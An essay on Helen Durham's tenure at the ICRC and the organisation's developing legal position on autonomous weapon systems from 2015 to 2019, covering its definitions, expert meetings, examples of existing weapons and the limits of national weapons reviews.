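# Helen Durham and the Red Cross position on autonomous weapons, 2015 to 2019

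## Helen Durham, the ICRC and the law that governs new weapons

Helen Durham (born 1968) is an Australian lawyer who works on international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that limits how armies may fight and protects people who are not, or no longer, fighting. From 2014 to 2022 she ran law and policy at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a Geneva-based humanitarian organisation that takes no side in wars. Her department's work included autonomous weapon systems, which in the ICRC's working definition are weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention.

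The ICRC's position on autonomous weapons became firmer during her time there. In 2014 it was asking states to think carefully before deploying any. By 2019 it wanted internationally agreed limits, and in 2021 it asked for new, legally binding rules. States have yet to agree on any such rules. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that in August 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, were still urging governments to "seize this moment". Durham's part in the change is harder to determine than her title suggests, because the ICRC issued most of its texts on the subject in its own name.

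### From Melbourne to Geneva

Durham began as a labour lawyer in Melbourne, working with the building unions. In the 1990s she volunteered to gather evidence from refugees from the former Yugoslavia, where women wanted the law to make clear that rape is a war crime, and she went on to write a doctorate on prosecuting such crimes. She told this story in 2025 on the Australian podcast Devpolicy Talks, in *Solving wicked humanitarian problems*. The Australian Red Cross hired her in 1996 to manage its work on the laws of war, according to *A career in international humanitarian law*, a profile in the lawyers' magazine LSJ. The Australian Women's Register entry *Durham, Helen* gives the date as 1997 and adds that she was in the ICRC's delegation at the 1998 Rome negotiations on the International Criminal Court.

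From 2002 Durham was the ICRC's legal adviser for the Pacific. She helped governments ratify international humanitarian law treaties and write them into domestic law, and trained military officers in the rules on conducting hostilities. After some years researching and teaching military law, she returned to the Australian Red Cross, and in 2012 became its director of international law and strategy.

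On 30 June 2014 the ICRC (2014) announced a new Directorate, its six-member executive. Durham took charge of international law and policy the next day, the first woman and the first non-Swiss person to hold the post. She served two four-year terms, and in 2022 the ICRC (2022) named the legal scholar Nils Melzer to the equivalent directorship.

Her portfolio covered the ICRC's legal division, its delegates to armed forces, its academic outreach and its policy work with governments and international bodies. She has said at different times that the department had 400 and 500 people, including about 150 lawyers and 100 former military officers. She sometimes chaired meetings of 200 diplomats, and estimated that she spent half her time in the field. Autonomous weapons were one of many issues she worked on, along with detention, sexual violence, nuclear weapons and how to get states to obey existing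 law.

The ICRC, founded in 1863, initiated the Geneva Conventions. Its mission is to protect and assist the victims of armed conflict, and to prevent suffering by promoting and strengthening humanitarian law. States write the treaties, so the ICRC has to persuade them, often in confidence. "Neutrality is a trade-off for access," Durham told the South Sydney Herald in 2014, explaining why ICRC staff who visit prisons do not testify before war crimes tribunals. The two parts of the mission can conflict. On the podcast, Durham recalled that colleagues in operations wanted to set up hospitals while her own team wanted to talk to the same government about not using a particular weapon.

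### The rules a new weapon has to meet

Jakob Kellenberger, then the ICRC's president, told a conference in San Remo in September 2011 that weapons law had grown along two tracks. On one track, states ban or restrict a particular weapon by treaty, as they did with small explosive projectiles in 1868 and later with chemical weapons, anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. The other consists of general rules for every weapon, including those not yet invented. Autonomous weapons had no treaty of their own when Durham took office, so the general rules governed them. Kellenberger's speech and the closing speech by Philip Spoerri, Durham's predecessor as director, appear in Kellenberger and Spoerri (2012), *International Humanitarian Law and New Weapon Technologies*.

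Three of these rules matter most. The ICRC (2011) set them out in *International Humanitarian Law and the Challenges of Contemporary Armed Conflicts* while discussing cyber attacks, but they apply to any means of attack.

- **Distinction.** An attacker may target fighters and military objectives, and may not target civilians or civilian objects. A military objective is something that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage. Fighters who are wounded or have surrendered are off limits too. If nobody can aim a weapon at a specific military objective, or limit its effects as the law requires, its use is indiscriminate and unlawful.
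- **Proportionality.** Even against a lawful target, an attack is illegal if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to "the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". There is no exchange rate between the two sides of that comparison. Somebody has to judge it, for a given attack, on what they know at the time.
- **Precautions in attack.** Those who plan and carry out an attack must do what is feasible to check that the target is a military one, choose means and methods that keep civilian harm to a minimum, and call the attack off if it looks likely to break either of the other rules.

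The ICRC gave the example of an automated sentry gun that asks an approaching person for a password and fires, or holds fire, depending on the answer. A civilian who does not speak the language cannot reply, and a badly wounded soldier may not be able to either. The gun's test therefore does not separate people the law protects from those it does not. A munition with sensors that recognise tanks is better at distinguishing lawful targets, since a tank in wartime is usually one. But the ICRC found it unclear how such a weapon could assess the likely harm to civilians near the tank, and without that assessment there is no proportionality judgement unless a person made one before launch.

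Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, is meant to catch such problems early. A state that is party to the Protocol and that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The state does this legal review itself, and no international body checks the result. The reference to circumstances is important because, as Spoerri said at San Remo, most weapons are not unlawful as such, and their lawfulness depends on how a force uses them. A reviewer therefore has to consider what the weapon is designed to do, as well as where and against what its users intend to employ it.

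The Martens Clause, which dates from the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule applies. Its legal force is disputed, and a background paper in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2014) reviews the positions. The International Court of Justice, in its opinion on nuclear weapons, regarded the clause as an effective way to address rapid change in military technology. Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, reads it as a failsafe that applies only where treaties leave gaps. William Boothby, a British specialist in weapons law, thinks the safer view is that public conscience develops the law by inspiring the people who negotiate treaties.

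The legality of autonomous weapons may depend on whether the clause is a binding standard or a moral guide. If it is binding, even a machine that could pick out lawful targets as reliably as a careful soldier might be illegal, on the ground that leaving a decision to kill to a machine offends humanity or public conscience. If the clause is only a moral guide, that objection is a reason to write a new treaty but prohibits nothing until states do so. The ICRC's paper leaned towards treating the clause as a legal test, at least for weapons that existing rules do not cover, though the ICRC added that the paper did not necessarily represent its institutional position.

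The obvious place for states to negotiate a new treaty would be the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty of 1980. States add separate protocols to it, each on one kind of weapon, such as the 1995 protocol banning blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single government can hold up the rest. They held informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016, then handed the subject to a formal body, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). The ICRC takes part without a vote, supplying papers and reading out statements such as *Autonomous weapons* (2016), which it delivered on 11 April of that year.

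### What the ICRC had said by 2011

Durham inherited a position, if a cautious one. The ICRC had written its 2011 report for an international conference of states and Red Cross and Red Crescent societies, and gave autonomous weapons less than two pages of it. The report placed them at the end of a progression. With a remote-controlled weapon such as a drone, a human operator directs and fires it from a distance, and responsibility clearly rests with that person and the party they fight for. An automated weapon, such as the sentry gun, works by itself once somebody has set it up. An autonomous weapon, as the ICRC then used the word, can learn or adapt as its surroundings change. Nobody had yet built one. (The ICRC later stopped relying on the line between automated and autonomous.)

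The ICRC doubted that such a weapon could ever obey the law. It called the programming task "monumental" and thought it might prove impossible, since the machine would have to distinguish a combatant from a civilian, an able fighter from a wounded one, and even a combatant from a hunter. It acknowledged that a machine might in theory behave better than a person, though there was no evidence yet that one could. A robot feels no grief for dead comrades and has no self-interest to protect, and human soldiers' record of respecting the law is, in the ICRC's words, "far from perfect, to say the least".

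Three questions followed. Is it morally acceptable to let machines make life-and-death choices? If an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime, is the programmer, the manufacturer or the commander who deployed it responsible? If nobody can say who is responsible, is it lawful to deploy the weapon? At San Remo two months earlier, Spoerri had been less worried about responsibility. He argued that a human switches on each robot, and that this person and their side remain responsible however long ago that happened.

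In 2011 the ICRC asked states to consider the legal, ethical and societal issues before developing or deploying these weapons, and not to use them prematurely, in conditions where nobody could guarantee respect for the law. It proposed no ban or limits, but said that existing rules "might need to be elaborated", which left room for the later demand.

### Who did the work

The ICRC held two expert meetings that shaped its thinking, and Durham's name does not appear in the record of either. The first was in Geneva from 26 to 28 March 2014, three months before she took office. Spoerri welcomed the guests. Knut Dörmann, head of the Legal Division, introduced the subject, and he, Kathleen Lawand and Neil Davison of the division's Arms Unit chaired the sessions. Durham was director by the time the full report came out that November, but her predecessor's team had planned and run the meeting.

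The second meeting took place at Versoix, outside Geneva, on 15 and 16 March 2016, well within her term. The annexes to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) give the programme and the list of participants. Dörmann opened the meeting and chaired the first session. Davison chaired the second, on existing weapons. Gilles Giacca, a legal adviser in the Arms Unit, chaired the sessions on emerging technology and on human control. Lawand chaired those on law and ethics and on next steps, and closed the meeting. The only other ICRC staff listed are two trainees, so Durham does not appear.

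All of these people belonged to the Legal Division, which Durham oversaw. As director, she was answerable for their work, and she probably agreed to any change in the ICRC's position. That is an inference from the organisation chart, however, and not a reason to credit her with the definitions or the arguments.

Others also did much of the public speaking. In April 2016 Lawand presented the ICRC's views to a London meeting of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, according to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons systems*. The head of policy, Hugo Slim (2018), spoke for the organisation in New Delhi in *Conflict, Rights and the Machine*. In January 2019 the director-general, Yves Daccord, told reporters that "killer robots" crossed a moral threshold, according to ABS-CBN's *Red Cross sounds alarm over use of 'killer robots' in future wars*.

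### What Durham said herself

Durham had encountered the subject before she moved to Geneva. On 19 November 2013 she chaired a panel at the Australian National University in Canberra to launch an issue of the *International Review of the Red Cross* on new technologies and warfare, which included the San Remo speeches. She sat on the journal's editorial board. Dörmann was also on the panel. According to the notice of the event, the ICRC's *Australia* (2013), the discussion covered autonomous robots, non-lethal weapons, nanotechnologies and the way states review new weapons. The notice does not report Durham's remarks, so the panel is evidence that she knew the debate but little evidence of her position in it.

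Durham's best-known line from the period comes from the 2014 interview about her appointment, which Julie McCrossin also published as *War and peace*. Durham called "the increasing disassociation between looking into the whites of people's eyes and killing" a very important issue to reflect on. She was talking about drones, nanotechnology and asymmetrical warfare. Her concern was distance, which Kellenberger had also raised at San Remo, where he warned that physical or emotional distance from an adversary makes abuses more likely. A drone still has an operator who decides when to fire, and Durham did not mention the further problem posed by a weapon that chooses its own target. Her stated priorities for the job were child soldiers, sexual violence and the safety of health workers.

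There is very little from her on autonomous weapons in the next five years. In September 2019 the ICRC's law and policy blog listed eight other posts by her, going back to 2016, and none has autonomous weapons in its title. They cover subjects such as detention, the Arms Trade Treaty, the nuclear ban treaty and women in war. TEDxSydney's *Helen Durham*, the notice for her 2015 TEDx talk, describes the talk as being about the survival of basic human values in conflict.

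The exception came in 2019. On 17 June Durham gave the closing keynote at a Geneva conference on armed conflict, announced in the Geneva Academy's *Black Magic, Zombies and Dragons* (2019). On 3 September she published an essay built on the same three images, *Black Magic* (2019), on the ICRC's blog. The black magic is the law's power to protect those who believe in it, the zombies are people whom governments label terrorists and treat as less than human, and the dragons are new weapons. Durham had been watching *Game of Thrones*, and seeing dragons burn a crowded city, with no regard for distinction, made her think about "the power of new weapons and the degree of human control". The comparison illustrates the weapons' power better than the question of human control, since a human rider directs the attack in the series.

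Durham wrote that international discussions were about setting limits on autonomy so that humans keep control of decisions to use force, and responsibility for them. She warned that heavy military investment in artificial intelligence might start an arms race in which states deploy weapons before they have thought through the risks. She argued that artificial intelligence should "augment – not replace – human judgment", and said the ICRC was still calling for internationally agreed limits.

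The keynote's two paragraphs on autonomous weapons are Durham's clearest statement on the subject from 2015 to 2019. It has four on cyber operations. The important sentences on autonomous weapons have "we" or "the ICRC" as their subject, so she was passing on a position the organisation already held, even though the blog carries a standard notice that its posts are not ICRC policy. The ICRC's newsletter that summer summarised the keynote as a plea for belief in international law, not as a speech about weapons, and separately listed a new ICRC paper on artificial intelligence and a talk by Davison on autonomous weapons.

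She may have done more in private. Asked on the podcast whether there was a certain amount of ICRC work that people cannot discuss, she answered "A large amount" and said she had signed many confidentiality clauses. She also made her most direct claim to a role there, three years after leaving the ICRC. She said the organisation had spent ten years asking states where humans must be involved in the chain of decision-making, and that when no satisfactory answer came, she worked with its president on a call to diplomats for a new treaty. Her account fits the online briefing at which the president, Peter Maurer, presented the ICRC's 2021 position, published as *We must decide what role we want human beings to play*. However, it is one person's memory and concerns events after 2019. Her wording in the interview is probably a fair guide to the size of her role. She said she was able to "lead a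 lot of those negotiations" on the treaty banning nuclear weapons, but that she "worked with the president" on autonomous weapons.

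## What the ICRC meant by "critical functions"

The ICRC was using the phrase "critical functions" before Durham took office. It built the first of its two expert meetings around the phrase and put it in the title of the second. The critical functions are selecting and attacking targets, as opposed to functions such as flying or navigating. A seabed mine that recognises a submarine and launches a torpedo at it is an autonomous weapon in this sense, even if its electronics are decades old. A drone that takes off, flies and lands by itself is not one if it fires only when a person tells it to.

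### The meetings in Geneva and Versoix

The Geneva meeting in March 2014 brought together officials from 21 states and 13 independent experts. It aimed to improve understanding of the issues and let governments compare views, according to the summary the ICRC (2014) published that May. The agenda ranged from civilian robots and military demand to law and ethics. The experts included Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist who worked on ethical restraints for armed robots, and Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch, which had published *The Case Against Killer Robots*.

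Twenty states and 14 experts came to Versoix two years later. Sixteen of the states had also been in Geneva, including the United States, Russia, China, Israel and the United Kingdom. By then, governments broadly agreed that humans must keep control over weapons, but not on what kind of control or how much. The ICRC had also begun asking states to set limits on autonomy, and it thought weapons already in service might show where those limits belonged. Participants therefore spent most of the first day on how existing weapons find and attack targets, and what restrictions armies place on them. The second day covered emerging technology, law and ethics, human control and what to do next.

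Both meetings followed the Chatham House Rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Many speakers let the ICRC print signed summaries of their talks, but comments from the floor are anonymous, including some of the main objections to the ICRC's definition.

### The wording in 2014 and in 2016

In 2014 the ICRC defined autonomous weapon systems as weapons that can "independently select and attack targets". It listed the critical functions as "acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets".

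The 2016 definition, in a background paper that Neil Davison and Gilles Giacca drafted for the ICRC, reduced the four functions to two. Selecting means to "search for or detect, identify, track, select" a target, and attacking means to "use force against, neutralize, damage or destroy" it. Under this definition, an autonomous weapon system is one that can do both "without human intervention".

Replacing "independently" was an improvement because the word invites argument about whether a machine can have a will of its own, and it is easier to establish whether a person intervened. The replacement phrase refers to what happens after activation, so a weapon that a soldier switches on can still qualify. The list of verbs under "attack" also shows that a weapon need not blow anything up. "Neutralize" could include electronic jamming, and the ICRC had told the CCW in May 2014 that its concern was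 human control over "the use of force of any type".

"Select" caused more trouble because the word appears in its own definition, which leaves open what selecting a target involves beyond finding it. Heather Roff, a political scientist who had surveyed more than 230 missiles and bombs from the five largest arms-exporting countries, told the Versoix meeting that "detection" might be a better word for what current weapons do. A sensor picks up an object, software compares it with stored target signatures, and the weapon fires if they match. Under the ICRC's wording, this process counts as selection.

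Alan Schuller, a lieutenant colonel teaching at the US Naval War College, disagreed. He argued that if a person gives a machine a narrowly defined target and the machine finds and hits exactly that, the person selected the target. If an artillery crew fires a shell towards a group of tanks and it homes in on one of them, the shell selects the tank in the ICRC's view, while on Schuller's account the crew may already have done so. Much of the dispute over how broad the definition is concerns the meaning of "select".

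### Why the ICRC did not measure sophistication

By 2014 the ICRC had dropped its 2011 idea that an autonomous weapon must be able to learn or adapt. Writers usually sorted military robots into remote-controlled, automated and autonomous machines, but the ICRC pointed out that one aircraft can be all three. A "remote-controlled" drone may navigate by itself and follow a programmed routine if it loses its radio link, while a person still decides what it fires at. It made more sense to classify the functions than the aircraft, and to look at the functions that lead to somebody being killed.

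Engineers at Versoix had another reason to doubt the distinction between automated and autonomous. Martin Hagström of the Swedish Defence Research Agency said that people tend to call familiar technology "automatic" and new technology "autonomous". He noted that the aerial torpedoes of the First World War were completely autonomous after launch. All three speakers in the session on definitions, including Davison, agreed that there was no clear boundary between the two.

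The ICRC therefore based its definition on "the role of the human". It reasoned that any weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself raises the same questions of law, responsibility and ethics, whether its makers call it "highly automated" or "fully autonomous".

A test of sophistication would also exempt some of the worst weapons. One speaker in Geneva said that a military willing to accept a high rate of failures and accidents could already build a weapon that selects and attacks targets with full autonomy. Such a weapon might be very crude, so a definition that required human-like reasoning would exclude it.

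### Trying the definition on real weapons

**C-RAM and Iron Dome** shoot down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. C-RAM is an American system for protecting bases, developed to meet a need that US forces identified in Iraq in 2004. Once it is activated, its radar detects a projectile, its computer estimates the trajectory, and its gun fires. Israel's Iron Dome fires interceptor missiles only at projectiles classified as serious threats under its settings.

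Brian Hall, of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, described C-RAM's safeguards to the Versoix meeting. A commander decides when to switch it on and can stop it at any time. The computer receives constant updates on the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft and calculates zones in which the gun may fire. Rounds that miss destroy themselves. Somebody asked whether a person could realistically intervene at the speed C-RAM operates. The answer was that it runs only for limited periods, which does not establish whether a person could intervene in time during those periods. In 2003, operators of another American defensive system, the Patriot, failed to prevent it from shooting down two friendly jets. Military researchers attributed this partly to operators trusting the automation too much.

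The ICRC's definition covers both C-RAM and Iron Dome, since nobody chooses which individual rockets to shoot down. Hall called C-RAM "semi-autonomous", while another speaker, the retired Indian air force officer Ajey Lele, called Iron Dome "fully autonomous", though the two systems do much the same job.

**Trophy**, also Israeli, protects tanks and other armoured vehicles. Its radar detects an incoming grenade or missile, its computer calculates whether the projectile will hit, and if so the system fires a burst of small metal balls at it. The crew normally leave it on for a whole journey, but it responds only to something flying at the vehicle. The definition covers Trophy too. Unlike C-RAM, Trophy moves with its vehicle, so whoever switches it on cannot know exactly who will be standing nearby when it fires. The speaker said there had been no reports of civilian casualties.

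**Sentry guns** guard borders and perimeters, and they are aimed at people. Israel's Sentry Tech detects and identifies a person and alerts an operator, who decides whether to fire by remote control, so the definition excludes it. The South Korean guns are harder to classify. The manufacturer of the Super aEgis advertised an autonomous firing mode, and the ICRC's paper listed the gun as capable of attacking by itself, but a participant at Versoix said that a human always launched the Korean guns' attacks. Both accounts could be right if the mode exists but nobody uses it. Such a gun would still count as autonomous, because the definition covers what a weapon "can" do.

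**Loitering munitions** are something between a missile and a drone. The operator launches one towards an area, where it circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. Israel's Harpy looks for radar signals that match its stored signatures and attacks their source without human approval. The definition clearly covers the Harpy. Its target library, search area and flying time limit what it can attack and when, but within those limits the user does not know in advance which radar it will hit, or at what moment.

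Others in this group are hard to classify because little about them is public. The ICRC's paper listed TARES, a German munition then in development with a range of 200 kilometres, among the weapons that select and attack targets with their own sensors. At the meeting, Roff cited it as an example of a weapon that still had a human in the loop.

**Encapsulated torpedo mines** are perhaps the most autonomous weapons on the list, and among the least futuristic. The American CAPTOR, which was out of service by 2016, was tethered to the seabed, compared passing sounds with the acoustic signatures of submarines, and released a torpedo when it found a match. It clearly fits the definition. Nobody could communicate with such mines once they were in place, so supervision was impossible. Some types shut down after a set number of weeks, while others stayed active until the battery ran out. The signature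 library protected civilian ships, as did the practice of telling other states where the mines were. One participant thought the sea a relatively uncluttered place for such weapons, but another replied that it was filling up with civilian vehicles.

Nearly all these weapons operated within tight limits, and the session on emerging technology considered what would happen if those limits were loosened. The ICRC saw two likely routes to new autonomous weapons. An army could change the software of a remote-controlled weapon, such as a sentry gun that already finds its own targets, so that it could fire without human permission. Or someone, not necessarily a state, could arm a cheap commercial robot. Speakers expected greater mobility to make weapons less predictable, because a mobile weapon would encounter situations its designers had not planned for. Several participants expected machine learning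 to make weapons less predictable too, particularly if a weapon kept learning after launch.

Roff described a case that the definition handles less well. A commander might choose an area but not the targets, then send out several semi-autonomous aircraft, ships and munitions that share information. She suggested that the combination would be an autonomous weapon even though no single machine in it would be.

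### The American and British definitions

The US and the UK were the only states at the Geneva meeting known to have a national policy on autonomous weapons. The US policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 of November 2012, resembles the ICRC's approach in that it focuses on the human's role. As the ICRC reported, the directive divides weapons into three groups.

- **Semi-autonomous ("in the loop").** The weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that a human operator has selected. The directive allows lethal use in attack and defence.
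- **Supervised autonomous ("on the loop").** The weapon selects and engages targets itself, but an operator can step in and stop it. The directive allows this for defending bases, ships and vehicles, though not for selecting people as targets.
- **Autonomous ("out of the loop").** The weapon selects and engages targets with no further human intervention. The directive allows some non-lethal uses, such as jamming equipment.

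Anything lethal that goes beyond these permissions needs special approval before development and again before deployment. The directive does not cover mines or cyber weapons. The Pentagon reissued it in January 2023 and kept the basic test of whether a weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention.

British policy used a much more demanding definition of autonomy. A 2011 doctrine note defined an automated system as one that follows set rules with predictable results. Its example was Phalanx, the naval gun system on which C-RAM is based. An autonomous system had to be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". John Stroud-Turp of the Ministry of Defence told the Versoix meeting that technology was extremely unlikely ever to produce such a system. The ministry was updating the note at the time, but its 2017 doctrine on unmanned aircraft kept the requirement.

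The three definitions sort the same weapons very differently.

| Weapon | ICRC, 2016 | US directive, 2012 | UK note, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-RAM, Iron Dome | Autonomous | Supervised autonomous | Automated |
| Trophy | Autonomous | Supervised autonomous | Automated |
| Sentry Tech | Not autonomous | Semi-autonomous | Automated |
| Harpy | Autonomous | Autonomous | Automated |
| CAPTOR | Autonomous | Outside the directive | Automated |

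Hall's description of C-RAM as semi-autonomous does not fit his own government's directive very well, because no operator selects the individual mortar round. In Geneva, an American speaker had given land-based missile defences as examples of supervised autonomous weapons.

The British column shows why the UK could say it had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any. Nobody had them under its definition, so the promise committed it to very little. Stroud-Turp also said that a human authorised every release of weapons, a more substantial commitment. But he acknowledged that some defensive systems could run in a highly automated mode, in which the human role was to set the parameters.

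### Was the definition too broad?

Some participants at Versoix said the ICRC's definition was too broad, particularly as a basis for regulation, because it included weapons that states already used and considered lawful. One added that states would need a narrower definition before they could agree on rules. For example, a government that relies on missile defences to protect its ships is unlikely to sign a treaty against "autonomous weapons" if the term includes those defences.

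Schuller went further, arguing that "select and engage", the American equivalent of the ICRC's phrase, identified weapons that deserved a careful look but not weapons that were legally objectionable. He cared whether an army had given a machine a combination of functions that amounted to the decision to kill. The ability to loiter for long might be harmless in one weapon but decisive in another. His test was whether a person could still reasonably predict that the weapon would comply with the law.

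The ICRC replied that it was using the definition to examine the full range of weapons, including those that "do not necessarily raise legal issues", and to learn what kept them within the law. It was not using the definition to develop new rules or establish a prohibition. A participant who supported this approach said a broad definition made it possible to find out which features mattered.

This is convincing as a defence of a research method, because nobody can find out what makes C-RAM acceptable by leaving it out of the study. The approach also produced a usable list of things to check, including the weapon's task, its type of target, its surroundings, how far it moves, how long it operates and whether anyone supervises it.

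But existing weapons are weaker evidence than the ICRC's argument needed. C-RAM and Iron Dome are both defensive, stationary, supervised and aimed at objects, so their record cannot show which of those features accounts for it. CAPTOR and Harpy are more informative, because states fielded CAPTOR without supervision and Harpy to search a wide area for targets to attack. Hall himself warned against drawing general lessons from C-RAM, saying that a function important to one system might not be important to another. Much of the reassurance about civilian harm consisted of speakers saying that nobody had reported any. States' legal reviews of such weapons would have been better evidence. The ICRC had suggested in 2014 that states share them, but a participant at Versoix found that difficult to imagine.

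The ICRC was right that it was not proposing a ban, but this did not fully answer the objection. It was already asking states for limits on autonomy, and its definition determined which weapons those limits might cover. States had reason to treat the definition as a possible first draft of a rule, and the ICRC later used it in a treaty proposal.

States could, however, adopt the ICRC's broad definition without banning every weapon it covers, by prohibiting some, restricting others and permitting the rest. One participant at Versoix made a similar suggestion, which was to work out how much human control existing law requires and use the answer to separate acceptable weapons from those that need regulation or prohibition.

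## Why national legal review was not enough

Several governments thought they could deal with autonomous weapons through the legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already required for any new weapon. *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2015) lists Canada, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands, the UK and the US as recommending it at the CCW's second expert meeting, in April 2015. (Mary Wareham coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wanted a ban.) The ICRC also favoured reviews, and had published a guide to them in 2006 and regularly urged states to carry them out. But it came to think that government lawyers, each working alone and mostly in secret, could not settle how much of the decision to use force a machine may take over.

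### How the request for limits developed

In *Meeting of States Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a statement to CCW members at the end of 2014, the ICRC proposed further study of how autonomy was developing in the critical functions of weapons. When the expert meeting opened on 13 April 2015, the ICRC said it was not "at this time" calling for a ban or a moratorium. It asked states to agree on a framework for judging what makes human control adequate and to share their legal reviews of weapons already in service.

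The ICRC went further in its closing statement that week, on 17 April. As Wareham reported, it said that encouraging national reviews was no substitute for considering international options on the limits to autonomy. This appears to be the first time it contrasted the two approaches.

In *International humanitarian law and the challenges of contemporary armed conflicts*, published in October 2015, the ICRC assumed that there should be limits on autonomous weapons. It wrote that states now needed to take "concrete steps to prevent the loss of human control", and that experience with existing weapons could show where the limits should lie.

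In its best-known statement on the subject, the ICRC said that "fundamental questions" about the human role in the use of force could not be left "solely" to national reviews. It wanted states to seek common ground on "where to fix the limits on autonomy". Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty provision on weapons reviews, quoted the statement in a briefing paper of April 2016.

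The briefing paper attributes these words to the CCW's annual meeting of November 2015. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2015 CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (2015) records two ICRC statements there, one in the general debate on 12 November and one in the session on autonomous weapons the next day. The ICRC's general statement, *Meeting of States Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), praises legal reviews but does not contain these words, so they almost certainly date from 13 November. Reaching Critical Will's account of the meeting, *Bombing, burning, and killer robots* (2015), confirms that the ICRC made the point.

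By 11 April 2016 the ICRC was telling the CCW that it "has called on States to set limits on autonomy", as if this were an established position. The ICRC has since dated its demand for internationally agreed limits to 2015. That date is fair, if slightly generous, because in 2015 it asked states to work out where the limits should lie and proposed none of its own. In April 2016 it still did not oppose the weapons as a class or their further development, and Kathleen Lawand, the head of its Arms Unit, repeated in London that month that it was not seeking a ban.

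The ICRC made the argument most fully in *Views of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2016), a six-page paper with no named author, written for the CCW's third expert meeting. According to Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2016), Gilles Giacca of the Arms Unit presented the ICRC's thinking on legal reviews at the meeting.

### From the duties of soldiers to the limits of review

The argument begins with the rules on conducting hostilities, which bind the parties to a conflict and the people who fight for them. "These obligations cannot be transferred to a machine," the ICRC wrote. A weapon cannot obey or break the law, so a person has to be able to use it lawfully.

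In October 2015 the ICRC relied more on doubts about programming, much as it had in 2011. It had "serious doubts" that autonomous weapons could comply with the law outside the narrowest scenarios and simplest environments. The April 2016 paper put more weight on whether the people responsible could foresee what the weapon would do. This is a stronger position, because better software could resolve doubts about programming, but people would still be legally responsible however capable the machine became.

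A legal reviewer has to foresee a weapon's effects. With an ordinary bomb, the reviewer can study its accuracy and blast and leave proportionality to the commander, who will know what the target is and who is near it. If the weapon finds its own target, the reviewer has to make some of that judgement, perhaps years before any attack. The ICRC said the reviewer would then need "a very high level of confidence" that the weapon could perform those tasks lawfully.

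The reviewer has to assess both how the weapon will behave in a given setting (predictability) and how often it works as intended (reliability). A weapon can have one without the other. For example, a Harpy that hit a matching radar on every flight would be perfectly reliable but not fully predictable.

Like the speakers at Versoix, the ICRC expected weapons to become harder to predict as they became more mobile or began to learn. It was also concerned about weapons that set their own goals, and about swarms, which may behave in ways that nobody could predict from studying one member. These changes also make testing less useful, since a test covers only the conditions that somebody thought to include.

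At the ICRC's meeting in Versoix, one speaker suggested letting a machine adapt in some functions while strictly limiting others, for example by allowing it to do anything except a list of forbidden actions. But the speaker pointed out that a weapon could also cause harm outside the attack itself. A ground robot with a tightly defined target but complete freedom over its route might drive through a village on the way. Another participant doubted that a weapon that modified itself could pass a legal review at all, because each change would in principle make it a new weapon that needed a new review.

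There was also no agreed way to test such weapons. The ICRC asked how a reviewer should measure predictability and reliability, and how much of each was enough. A speaker at Versoix said that civilian engineers had no standards for testing autonomous systems either, and had not agreed on what failure rate to tolerate. Another speaker said that the Patriot missile system had apparently had two friendly-fire incidents in 13 engagements during one period of operations. Whether a reviewer should reject a weapon with that record depends partly on how much risk is acceptable, which testing cannot determine.

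Few states carried out reviews. Article 36 put the number known to have a procedure at under 30, although more than 170 states had joined the Protocol. In April 2015, Wareham recorded only two states, the US and Israel, as explicitly keeping open the option of acquiring fully autonomous weapons. Neither had joined the Protocol, though the US reviews its weapons as national policy. Article 36 found no evidence that any review had stopped a state from adopting a problematic weapon, but states do not have to publish their reviews, so a successful veto might never become public.

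Reviewing an autonomous weapon is difficult, and many states do not try. On their own, these problems are an argument for better reviews. Agreed test methods, more engineers on review teams and more states taking part would address most of them.

A legal review applies a standard, but states had not agreed on how much human control over a weapon the law requires. Two competent reviewers could agree on every test result for the same weapon and still disagree about whether it left enough control to a person. Each government would then follow its own answer. Article 36 made this argument for international limits more clearly than the ICRC did. The ICRC also thought that ethics might rule out some weapons that the law would allow, and a purely legal review would not identify those.

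### A fixed weapon compared with a roaming one

The April 2016 paper lists eight factors that affect whether a person can use an autonomous weapon lawfully. Six are familiar from the study of existing weapons, including the weapon's task and whether anyone supervises it. The other two are how far the weapon can adapt and how reliable it is, including how well it resists hacking.

The ICRC then compared two weapons. The first resembles existing missile and rocket defences, while the second is hypothetical.

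| Factor | Fixed weapon | Roaming weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Task | One | Several, or adaptable |
| Targets | A limited type | Different types |
| Environment | Simple and uncluttered | Complex and cluttered |
| Movement | None | Over a wide area |
| Operating time | Limited | Possibly long |

A reviewer might conclude that the fixed weapon is predictable enough for its operator to remain responsible for what it does. The ICRC said the conclusion "may be very different" for the roaming weapon, but did not say that the roaming weapon would be unlawful.

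The defensive purpose of most fixed systems does not change this assessment. The law treats both defensive and offensive uses of force as attacks, so a gun that protects a base has to meet the same rules as a munition that searches for tanks. Fixed systems do better because they operate where there are few civilians and little happens that their designers did not expect.

The comparison clearly shows the two ends of the range, but it changes five factors at once and leaves out reliability and supervision. Many real weapons fall in between. CAPTOR stays in one place but waits for weeks unsupervised, and Trophy does a single job but moves with its vehicle. The ICRC gave no weighting or thresholds for the factors, so a reviewer using the list would know what to look at but not when to reject a weapon.

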